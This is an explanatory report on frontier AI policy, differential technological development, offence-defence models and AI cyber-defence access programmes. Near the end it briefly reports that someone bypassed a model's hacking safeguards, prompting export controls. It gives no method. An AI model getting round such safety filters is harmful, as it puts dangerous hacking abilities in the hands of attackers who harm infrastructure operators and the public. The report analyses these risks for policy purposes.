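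Delay is the most obvious drawback. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would grow by about a third during a 60-day review. American developers would all face the same wait, but foreign ones could keep selling elsewhere. Hospitals and water companies would also wait for a model that could find flaws in their software before criminals did. Gottheimer wants developers to share dangerous models with critical infrastructure operators before release, which would shorten this wait. It would also be sensible to exempt updates that only tighten safeguards, so that a review doesn't delay fixing a known weakness.

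Another objection is that the government lacks the staff. If ten developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, the NSA would have about five reviews under way at any time, or ten if it extended them all. Each review would need people who understand both frontier models and the relevant weapons, and experienced evaluators are scarce. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In June, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had no formal authorization from Congress. The draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for it. Without similar funding, the government could miss most of its review deadlines, after which developers could release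 their models anyway.

Large firms could also use the rules to their advantage, because they can afford lawyers and long reviews that would put a start-up out of business. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that its spending threshold exempts smaller companies, which is convincing because the threshold is $1 billion over three years. A more serious danger is that big developers gain influence over the people who check them. Testers depend on these developers for technical explanations and may hope to work for them later. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence. An NSA review would avoid paid auditors, but much of it would be secret, so outsiders would struggle to notice if the agency became too lenient.

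These objections are stronger against requiring permission than against requiring access. Compulsory access gives officials information they cannot otherwise rely on getting, and it mainly takes staff time. A permission requirement adds the full burden of delay, and customers could take approval to mean that a model is safe when the tests have only failed to find a danger. The American AI Security Act falls between the two, since reviewers could insist on safeguards but could not hold a model back indefinitely. That seems a reasonable balance if Congress pays for the testers and changes what happens at the deadline.

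### Federal override of state law

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

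Supporters want one set of rules because complying with 50 is expensive. By March, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills on AI, according to Mills. Frontier developers face a smaller burden than that number suggests, since most bills fail and many concern other uses of AI. The three main state laws on frontier models are also similar, except that Illinois requires an audit.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, leaving states unable to respond to a new danger even if Congress did nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but said its sweeping override of state law made it harmful overall. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against such an override in July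 2025, and a later attempt to put one in a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July has a narrower override. It would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might be a fair trade today, because the Act would require audits nationwide and only Illinois already does. The trade would get worse over time, because federal officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and states could not fill the gaps. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one and displacing only the weaker ones. Developers would then face more than one set of rules, but states could still correct a federal mistake. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December.

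### What the November elections changed

According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the result doesn't clearly show support for testing models.

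Several supporters of mandatory rules will have more power in the new Congress, which takes office in January. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further. He also wants the current Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her plan calls for federal safety standards and "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

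Trump's opposition to binding rules remains the largest obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take many more. Trump might accept a federal law that overrides state laws, which his administration has sought, but many Democrats would refuse to pass one without strong federal duties in return.

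State laws do not need the president's signature. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Unless Congress agrees on an override, a state is more likely than the federal government to impose the next compulsory audit or test.

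## What is differential technological development, and how does it differ from slowing everything down?

Differential technological development means getting protective technologies in place before dangerous ones. It differs from a general slowdown, which delays the protective technologies too. It also applies to whole technologies, while laws on testing deal with one model at a time.

### How Bostrom's argument developed

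In 2002, Bostrom argued that a leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few illegal factories do limited harm, but not for microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, since a single release could kill everyone. He thought such robots would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so he wanted the defence in place before many countries could attack. He considered an advance neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless it came from "countries we identify as responsible". That exception is hard to apply, because rival governments each tend to see themselves as the responsible one.

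Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) responds to the objection that steering technology is futile. Scientists who face funding cuts often say that somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom calls a version of this the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if that is true, policy can influence when a technology arrives, who gets it first and in what circumstances. The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes the main passages from the book.

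Bostrom also notes that scientists almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their funding. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. A country that expects others to develop the technology will suffer the harm either way, so it may as well develop it too and get the benefit. The same reasoning leads both developers to choose haste in the care-or-haste game.

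In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Banning nuclear physics would probably have failed, because students would have guessed the secret and foreign scientists would have rediscovered it.

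A period of vulnerability begins with the discovery of a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The period ends when protective technology makes the damage tolerable, or when people lose the ability to cause it. If no protection is possible, the period may never end, and slowing the technology only delays the danger. Bostrom therefore also considers much more intrusive policing and stronger global governance. He regards it as an open question whether any black balls exist.

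### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on some technologies changing how dangerous others are. In the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one reader of the paper suggested that inventing a beneficial technology, a "white ball" in Bostrom's urn metaphor, can make technologies not yet invented less dangerous. For example, a century of medical progress has reduced the risk of a global pandemic caused by humans.

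Differential technological development also assumes that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Sandbrink on the 2022 paper, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Europeans would have had to share them, and nobody can test this, but it is at least plausible that far fewer people would have died.

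Finally, the argument assumes that permanent bans are hard to keep. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but these largely failed because software is easy to copy. Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better because bombs need rare materials and large plants. Most countries ban human reproductive cloning, and the bans appear to have held because few people want it. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight. His examples are not a random sample, but they suggest that bans are weakest when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand.

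### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into three kinds by how they reduce risk. The last column applies the definitions to the invented attack on a water company.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example | Against a model that could attack the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the dangerous technology | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons | Training the model to refuse such requests |
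| Defensive technology | Leaves the dangerous technology as it is and reduces the risk from it | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break | Repairing the company's software |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | Selling a narrower model that cannot hack |

A safety technology works only if whoever controls the dangerous technology cooperates. Sandberg recounts that the US military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, was slow to install them and may have set the codes to a string of zeros. A defensive technology can work without an attacker's cooperation. For example, a water company can repair its own software to protect itself from hackers. But defensive technology has to reach everyone at risk, including small companies with no security staff. A substitute has to be good enough that people give up the riskier product.

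Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims for the idea as they revised their paper. They first proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation. In the revised abstract, they call it "one lens" for finding options that governments should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also gave the approach a new name.

### Ten years without protection

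The longer a dangerous technology exists without protection against it, the greater the total risk of disaster. Suppose the technology arrives in year 10 and the protection in year 20, with a 2% chance of disaster in each year between. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Total risk |
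|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18% |
| Protection comes 4 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 years | 11% |
| Protection comes 4 years sooner and danger 4 years later | Year 14 | Year 16 | 2 years | 4% |
| Both come 4 years later | Year 14 | Year 24 | 10 years | 18% |
| Everything moves at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 years | 33% |
| Everything moves at double speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 10% |

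Bringing the protection forward by four years reduces the risk as much as delaying the danger by four years, because the risk depends only on the gap between their arrivals. Funders who cannot slow a dangerous technology can therefore still do some good by speeding up the protection. This remains true after the danger has arrived, and Sandbrink and colleagues likewise found that the approach may be useful even when a harmful technology is already widespread.

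Delaying both by four years postpones the risk but leaves it at 18%. A permanently slower pace is worse because it leaves the world exposed for 20 years instead of ten. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need to specify whether they want a pause, after which everything resumes at its old speed, or slower progress throughout.

### When a general slowdown helps

A pause does reduce the total risk if other useful work continues during it. Suppose a government needs until year 15 to train inspectors and pass laws, which will cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. Without a pause, the world faces five years at 2% and five at 0.5%, for a total risk of about 12%. If both technologies arrive five years later, the inspectors are ready when the danger appears, so the world faces ten years at 0.5% and the total risk falls to about 5%.

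The pause would not help if the government did not use it, or started work only once the danger was visible. It would also prolong any other threat that the delayed technologies would have removed. If that threat carries a 0.3% chance of disaster each year, five more years of it add about 1.5 percentage points of risk. In this example the pause is still worthwhile, but a larger background threat or a less effective inspectorate could reverse the result.

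Slowing technology so that institutions can catch up also changes the order of progress, but institutions are not technologies in the everyday sense. The broader idea of differential intellectual progress covers such cases. It means prioritizing knowledge that reduces risk, including philosophy, social science and better ways to run institutions, over knowledge that increases it. In AI, it would mean solving the scientific and philosophical problems of safety faster than researchers make models more capable. Taken far enough, it could justify slowing technology as a whole while political understanding improves.

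The boundary between the two ideas depends on what counts as technology. Bostrom's 2019 paper counts scientific ideas and institutional designs as technology. Sandbrink and colleagues considered the name "differential progress" and saw merit in a broader definition, but chose a term that fitted existing research on responsible innovation.

### General acceleration

Some people would rather speed up everything. They argue that technological, economic and social progress have historically gone together with better lives and a greater ability to cope with problems, so more progress should bring more of both. *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, summarizing this argument.

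Christiano replies that progress will eventually reach its limits. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the next century more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened, just 100 years sooner. Preventing a permanent catastrophe, by contrast, would benefit every later generation. One reader of the post objected that the limits may be too distant to matter, since people keep finding ways to get more value from the same resources.

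The last row of the table offers a better argument for general acceleration, since doubling the pace there cuts the total risk from 18% to 10%. In 2002, Bostrom made a related argument for the early development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could then shorten the wait for defences against other technologies, including self-copying robots. Sandberg describes a similar case for a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, which he says AI safety researchers still debate.

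Both arguments assume that going faster does not make people more careless. If doubling the pace also doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the total risk over five years would be back to about 18%. In a race between AI companies, where speed comes partly from skipping safety work, some increase in yearly risk seems likely.

### A halt to frontier AI

Supporters of a halt want developers to stop until they can show that going further is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This would delay the dangerous technology until protections were ready, whereas a pause of fixed length could end sooner. The prohibition would be an extreme form of differential development if safety research continued in the meantime.

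The main uncertainty is whether that research could continue. A halt would shorten the gap if safety researchers can learn what they need from existing models. But if they need to study more capable models that nobody is allowed to build, the halt would delay both sides, as in the fourth row of the table.

A halt also requires nearly everyone to take part. If ten groups could each build a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to, the chance that none of them builds it is only 35%. But if ten funders each independently have just a 20% chance of paying for a protective technology, the chance that at least one pays is 89%. Sandberg uses this difference to argue for speeding up protection, although one willing funder may not be enough to put a defence into wide use.

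Frontier AI is in some ways easier to stop than encryption was, because training it needs large, visible data centres. But demand for it is enormous, and several governments and companies would have to agree to stop.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes a long delay instead of a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. As in the inspector example, the plan's value depends on what governments and researchers do with the extra years. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls the plan's premise absurd. The plan relies on a deal between the United States and China, and neither government has announced any limits on training.

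### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in 2023. The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists it beside Bostrom's idea as a theory of defensive technology. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to direct its development towards protection, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease and more secure software. He also favours defences that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. Bostrom, by contrast, was willing to consider mass surveillance if a technology became dangerous enough.

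Defensive acceleration focuses mostly on speeding up protective technologies, whereas Bostrom's principle gives equal weight to slowing dangerous ones. This is a difference of emphasis, since Buterin also discussed, in 2025, building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in case humanity needed time to prepare.

His approach relies on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. If defence becomes cheaper and more effective, people should use more of it and attackers should succeed less often. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, another forum post, sees a lot of merit in this but criticizes a "naive" version, in which innovation alone is enough to give defenders the advantage. In the arrival-gap example, the danger ends only when the water company installs the software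 repair, which may be years after its invention. Faster research would do little if the delay came from factories, budgets or customers who had not heard of the problem. Defensive acceleration also requires someone to recognize protective technologies in advance, which is difficult when the same discovery can help both sides.

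## Can the order in which technologies arrive be steered?

To steer technology, people need to foresee what an invention will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are "sometimes viable". Critics doubt that both are viable often enough to matter, and some distrust whoever would do the steering.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value. The censors let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation of his book to help develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg recounts both stories and connects the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects to the Collingridge dilemma. People have the most influence over a technology when it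 is new, but few have heard of it by then.

Some connections between technologies are too remote for anyone to foresee. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* points out that nuclear weapons depended on metallurgy, but early metallurgists could hardly have suspected that their work would lead there.

A technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could tell before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be unusually destructive. Steady trends also help. For example, the falling cost of reading DNA suggests that it will eventually be almost impossible to keep a genome private. When a technology spreads slowly, engineers can see what goes wrong and respond, as they did by adding seat belts to cars.

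*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a formal case for deliberately creating that kind of delay. A regulator limits how fast a technology can scale up and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives, which gives people time to learn about the harms and reduce them. This would suit a technology whose early failures are small, but it would help much less with one whose first misuse could cause a catastrophe.

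### Technologies that protect and endanger

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes several technologies that are hard to classify even when people know how they work. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. A vaccine protects people, but an army could vaccinate its own side and then spread the disease among its enemies. Geoengineering might limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen found that well-informed people often said the right answer was obvious, but some gave the opposite answer from others.

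Nielsen asks whether differential technological development is a useful category at all. Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. But he has no doubts about fire-resistant building materials or safer aircraft, and he thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. He recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess the harder cases.

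*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that settling whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal in either case is to move the balance towards defence. But a funder still has to know whether a particular project would help defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up offence, and considers how to steer the balance an open question.

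### What happens when both sides improve?

A tool that finds software flaws is useful both to criminals and to the company they want to attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens as both sides invest more in such tools.

Suppose a water company's software contains *N* unknown flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders independently find and repair *D*. The defenders miss a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the attackers can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws they can use. The results below assume 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

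| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | about 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | about 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both sides helps the attackers. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, extra effort helps the defenders, because they have already repaired most of what the attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along its border but a large enough one can defend every point.

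The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one or more weak points, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor defending a ship has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, two get through on average, and if 100 face 100, 20 do. The defenders can't solve this by launching ever more interceptors at each missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. So as both sides spend more, more missiles hit the ship.

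The software result depends on generous assumptions, including that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Real companies update their software constantly, so to win in the long run, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than programmers create them. However, if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

The assumption of equal effort is probably the weakest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. Leading technology companies will probably do so, but a small water company might not. If better tools let attackers find all 100 flaws while the company still finds only 10, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 90.

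*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less optimistic about heavy investment in defence. In its model, the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's AI. The more the defender has invested, the more there is to weaken, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it. This result doesn't strictly contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, who increase both sides' investment together, because it assumes the attacker's investment stays fixed.

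A head start for defenders would help in the software model. If both sides find 50 flaws, attackers have 25 they can use. If defenders get better tools first and find 90 while attackers are still at 50, attackers have only 5 they can use. The tool is the same in both cases, so even when a technology helps both sides, a funder can sometimes do good by controlling who gets it first.

### Does holding back just give away the lead?

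One objection to delaying a dangerous technology is that a less careful rival country may develop it instead. This objection is much weaker against speeding up protective technologies, which costs a country money but doesn't require it to concede anything to its rivals.

Some technological leads also last long enough to make delay possible. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used this since 2018 to restrict China's access to them. People in the industry told Nielsen that the machines are surprisingly hard to copy, and he guessed in 2024 that a rival might need well over a decade to do it. Public opposition can also delay a technology without a ban. Nielsen thinks it probably made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, despite their commercial potential.

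*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a different argument against slowing down. In its model, large organizations use the newest technology and small ones get it *T* years later. If science advances at a rate of *g* a year, the large organizations' capabilities are (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> times those of the small ones. With a ten-year lag, that is a lead of 22% when *g* is 2% and 48% when it is 4%. Slower science would therefore help small groups of attackers catch up with the governments that defend against them. If AI gave small groups half of the capabilities they currently have to wait for, the leads would shrink to about 10% and 19%, but governments would still have a larger lead with faster science.

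This argument assumes that the lag stays the same and that the attackers are small, so it doesn't apply to a government planning an attack. It is also an argument against slowing all of science. Slowing only one dangerous branch might hinder defenders very little.

Delay can fail even if no rival catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI, including one that caps the level of risk at any moment. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate assumes, the cap increases the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Development has to slow so much that a low monthly risk adds up over many more months. The result depends partly on how the model measures hazards.

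### Who decides what is safe?

Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it. Sandberg notes that established industries often claim to be protecting the public when they try to keep out competitors. A policy of favouring "safe" technologies would give them another argument. Nielsen adds that solving technology's problems with more technology shifts power towards the people who build it, even if they mean well.

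Governments and investors already decide every year which research to fund, usually without asking how one technology will affect the danger from another. Having several independent funders would reduce the risk that one funder's mistake or conflict of interest blocks a good defence, but it would also increase the risk that at least one pays for something dangerous in the belief that it is protective. Projects whose benefits outsiders can measure, such as filters that remove viruses from the air, are safer choices than projects whose benefits people may never agree on, such as brain implants meant to make humanity safer.

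### Nielsen's safety loop

Nielsen thinks societies do well at safety when customers suffer the harm quickly and visibly. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers rapidly learned to build safer planes. He calls this feedback the safety loop.

The loop works badly when the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. It worked when refrigerator manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with gases called CFCs, making kitchens safer. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which no customer could have noticed at home. Governments had to step in because manufacturers had no market incentive to fix the problem.

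Nielsen therefore wants markets and public institutions to reward safer technology much more strongly, while preserving the values of a liberal society. One option is a safety tax equal to the harm a product is expected to cause. Suppose a product would earn its maker $50 million a year but has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage, and therefore the tax, is $100 million a year. A safer version would cost $30 million more to make and have a tenth of the risk.

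| | Risky version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a tax | $50 million | $20 million |
| Profit with an accurate tax | loss of $50 million | $10 million |
| Profit if officials underestimate both risks by a factor of five | $30 million | $18 million |

Without the tax, the company sells the risky version. An accurate tax makes the safer version the only profitable one. But if officials estimate both risks at a fifth of their true size, the company still sells the risky version and pays the tax.

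The tax therefore requires someone who can estimate the risk of rare disasters reasonably well and has no stake in the answer. For a technology that nobody has invented yet, there may be nothing to base an estimate on. Nielsen notes that the economist Elinor Ostrom stressed how hard it is to tax harms that are difficult to measure. The tax also has to cover imports, or production will move abroad.

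He also suggests ways to fund protection that everyone wants but nobody wants to pay for alone. One is a dominant assurance contract, which encourages people to pledge money to a project by offering them a small bonus if it misses its funding target. Another is a venture capital fund that invests in protective technologies, perhaps with money from safety taxes.

All this could slow economic growth. Nielsen thinks it plausible that growth has been slower since about 1970 partly because societies began to demand more safety. He considers some loss of growth worthwhile but suspects that a society that gave safety absolute priority would harm itself in the long run. He says that in his notes he does better at stating these problems than at solving them.

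### The available levers

Governments already have several ways to change when technologies arrive.

| Lever | How it works | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed | Speeds up protection | The funder may choose the wrong project |
| Guaranteed purchases | A buyer promises in advance to pay for a product that meets a set standard | Speeds up protection | The buyer has to describe a product that doesn't exist yet |
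| Prizes | Pay whoever solves a stated problem | Speed up protection | Inventors must find the money to start |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for the harm they cause | Delays danger and rewards safer products | Companies cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than their assets |
| Standards | Keep products off the market until they are safe enough | Delay danger and create demand for protection | Established companies may influence the rules |
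| Limits on publication | Keep dangerous details secret | Delay danger | Others may rediscover the details, and defenders lose access too |

Companies often expect too little profit from protective products to justify developing them, and guaranteed purchases can solve this problem. Suppose a vaccine against a possible pandemic would cost $800 million to develop. A company expects a 10% chance that the pandemic happens, in which case it would sell 400 million doses at a profit of $5 each. Its expected profit is $200 million, so it doesn't start. If a government promises to buy 200 million doses at the same price, the company would make $1 billion on those doses if the vaccine works, which gives it a reason to go ahead. The government pays nothing if the vaccine fails.

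A research grant of $800 million could also get the work started, but taxpayers would lose the money if the research failed. A prize of $1 billion would reward success but wouldn't ensure that anyone manufactured any doses. *The Economics of Climate Innovation* (Dugoua and Moscona, 2025) stresses that policies should match a technology's maturity. Grants make sense when nobody knows how to build something, and purchases when people can build it but it costs too much.

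Secrecy can be effective for a while. Under a 1952 law, the US government can issue secrecy orders that stop inventors from publishing patents that might threaten national security. According to Sandberg, these orders appear to have kept technologies out of the public domain, and they reduced later inventions based on those technologies even after the government lifted them. This is a success when the invention is a weapon, but a loss when someone could have used it to build a defence.

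Speeding up protective technologies is usually easier than delaying dangerous ones, partly because delay requires nearly everyone to take part. It is also more popular, since researchers compete for new grants and resist cuts to their field. Funding works best on neglected problems and on improvements to existing technologies. It may do little if progress is held back by a lack of ideas.

### Two attempts at delay

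In 1996, the US Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which excluded most work on embryonic stem cells. In 2001, a new policy allowed federal funding for research on 61 existing cell lines. The restriction reduced the federal government's role but did not stop the field, because private funders carried on throughout and some states paid for research themselves to keep it from moving overseas.

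A ban on blinding laser weapons has done better. Countries agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons in battle, and it took effect in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868 that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used. Interest in the weapons now appears low, although militaries have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get around the ban.

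As with human cloning, low demand probably made the laser ban easier to keep. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, whereas patients, universities and companies all wanted stem cell treatments. The laser ban is encouraging evidence that governments can act before there are victims, but it is little evidence of whether they could delay a technology that would make its owner rich or much more powerful.

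### How solar power became cheap

Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy as their precedent for steering technology. Governments wanted a substitute for fossil fuels and paid people to use it before it was competitive, and it became much cheaper.

*Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026) describes the theory behind such subsidies. Companies tend to improve the technologies they already sell, so fossil fuels had a head start that would have lasted a long time without government action. Temporary taxes or subsidies can redirect research towards clean energy.

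The price of solar panels fell by 75% between 2010 and 2015. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) used a model of the industry to estimate how much of its growth came from subsidies to buyers. Without the subsidies, installations over those years would have been 51% lower if manufacturers' technology had still developed as it did. But with fewer customers, manufacturers would also have had less reason to improve their panels. Taking that into account, installations would have been 78% lower.

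German subsidies led manufacturers to innovate, and Gerarden estimates that 86% of the additional installations resulting from this innovation were outside Germany. A country that pays for protective technology may therefore help everyone, including countries that contribute nothing, which gives each government a reason to wait for another to pay.

Along with subsidies to buyers, cheaper purified silicon and China's subsidies to manufacturers helped lower the cost of solar panels. Gerarden attributes between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs to panels that convert more sunlight into electricity. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik studied about four decades of falling costs. They found that better conversion was the largest factor in the design of the panels, and that policies to expand the market played a critical role,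 according to MIT News. Both studies support the idea that demand can speed up a technology, though no one can observe what would have happened without the subsidies.

Panel prices have also fallen fairly regularly, by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so three doublings cut the price roughly in half. A government that buys panels early brings later price cuts forward, and the lower prices attract more buyers. A protective technology that has to be custom-built for each customer would probably benefit less.

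The coal case is a poor guide to technologies that one person could use to cause a disaster. Replacing 90 of 100 similar coal plants cuts their emissions by 90%, even if the other ten never close. People who burn coal want electricity and will switch when another source is cheaper, but someone who wants to start a pandemic will not switch to a harmless virus at any price. Safer substitutes could still reduce accidents in ordinary laboratories, but stopping a deliberate attack would take vaccines, better detection or limits on access to dangerous materials.

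## What has been done to put protection ahead of danger in AI?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to go on general sale. It gave the model to selected defenders instead, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

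Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but it blocks certain high-risk requests in biology and hacking. If its filters flag a question about life sciences research, another model, Opus 5, handles it instead, according to R&D World. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to certain US organizations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

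This saves Anthropic from training a separate, weaker model for the public. But anyone who gets past Fable's filters can use the abilities Anthropic meant to restrict. A reported bypass led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on earlier versions of both models in June.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking and restricted it in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities, and planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

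Since October, security workers have been able to apply to Anthropic for three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
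| Red Team Access | Authorized practice attacks, writing attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The Firefox figure is better evidence of protection because attackers can still use a flaw that somebody has found but not fixed.

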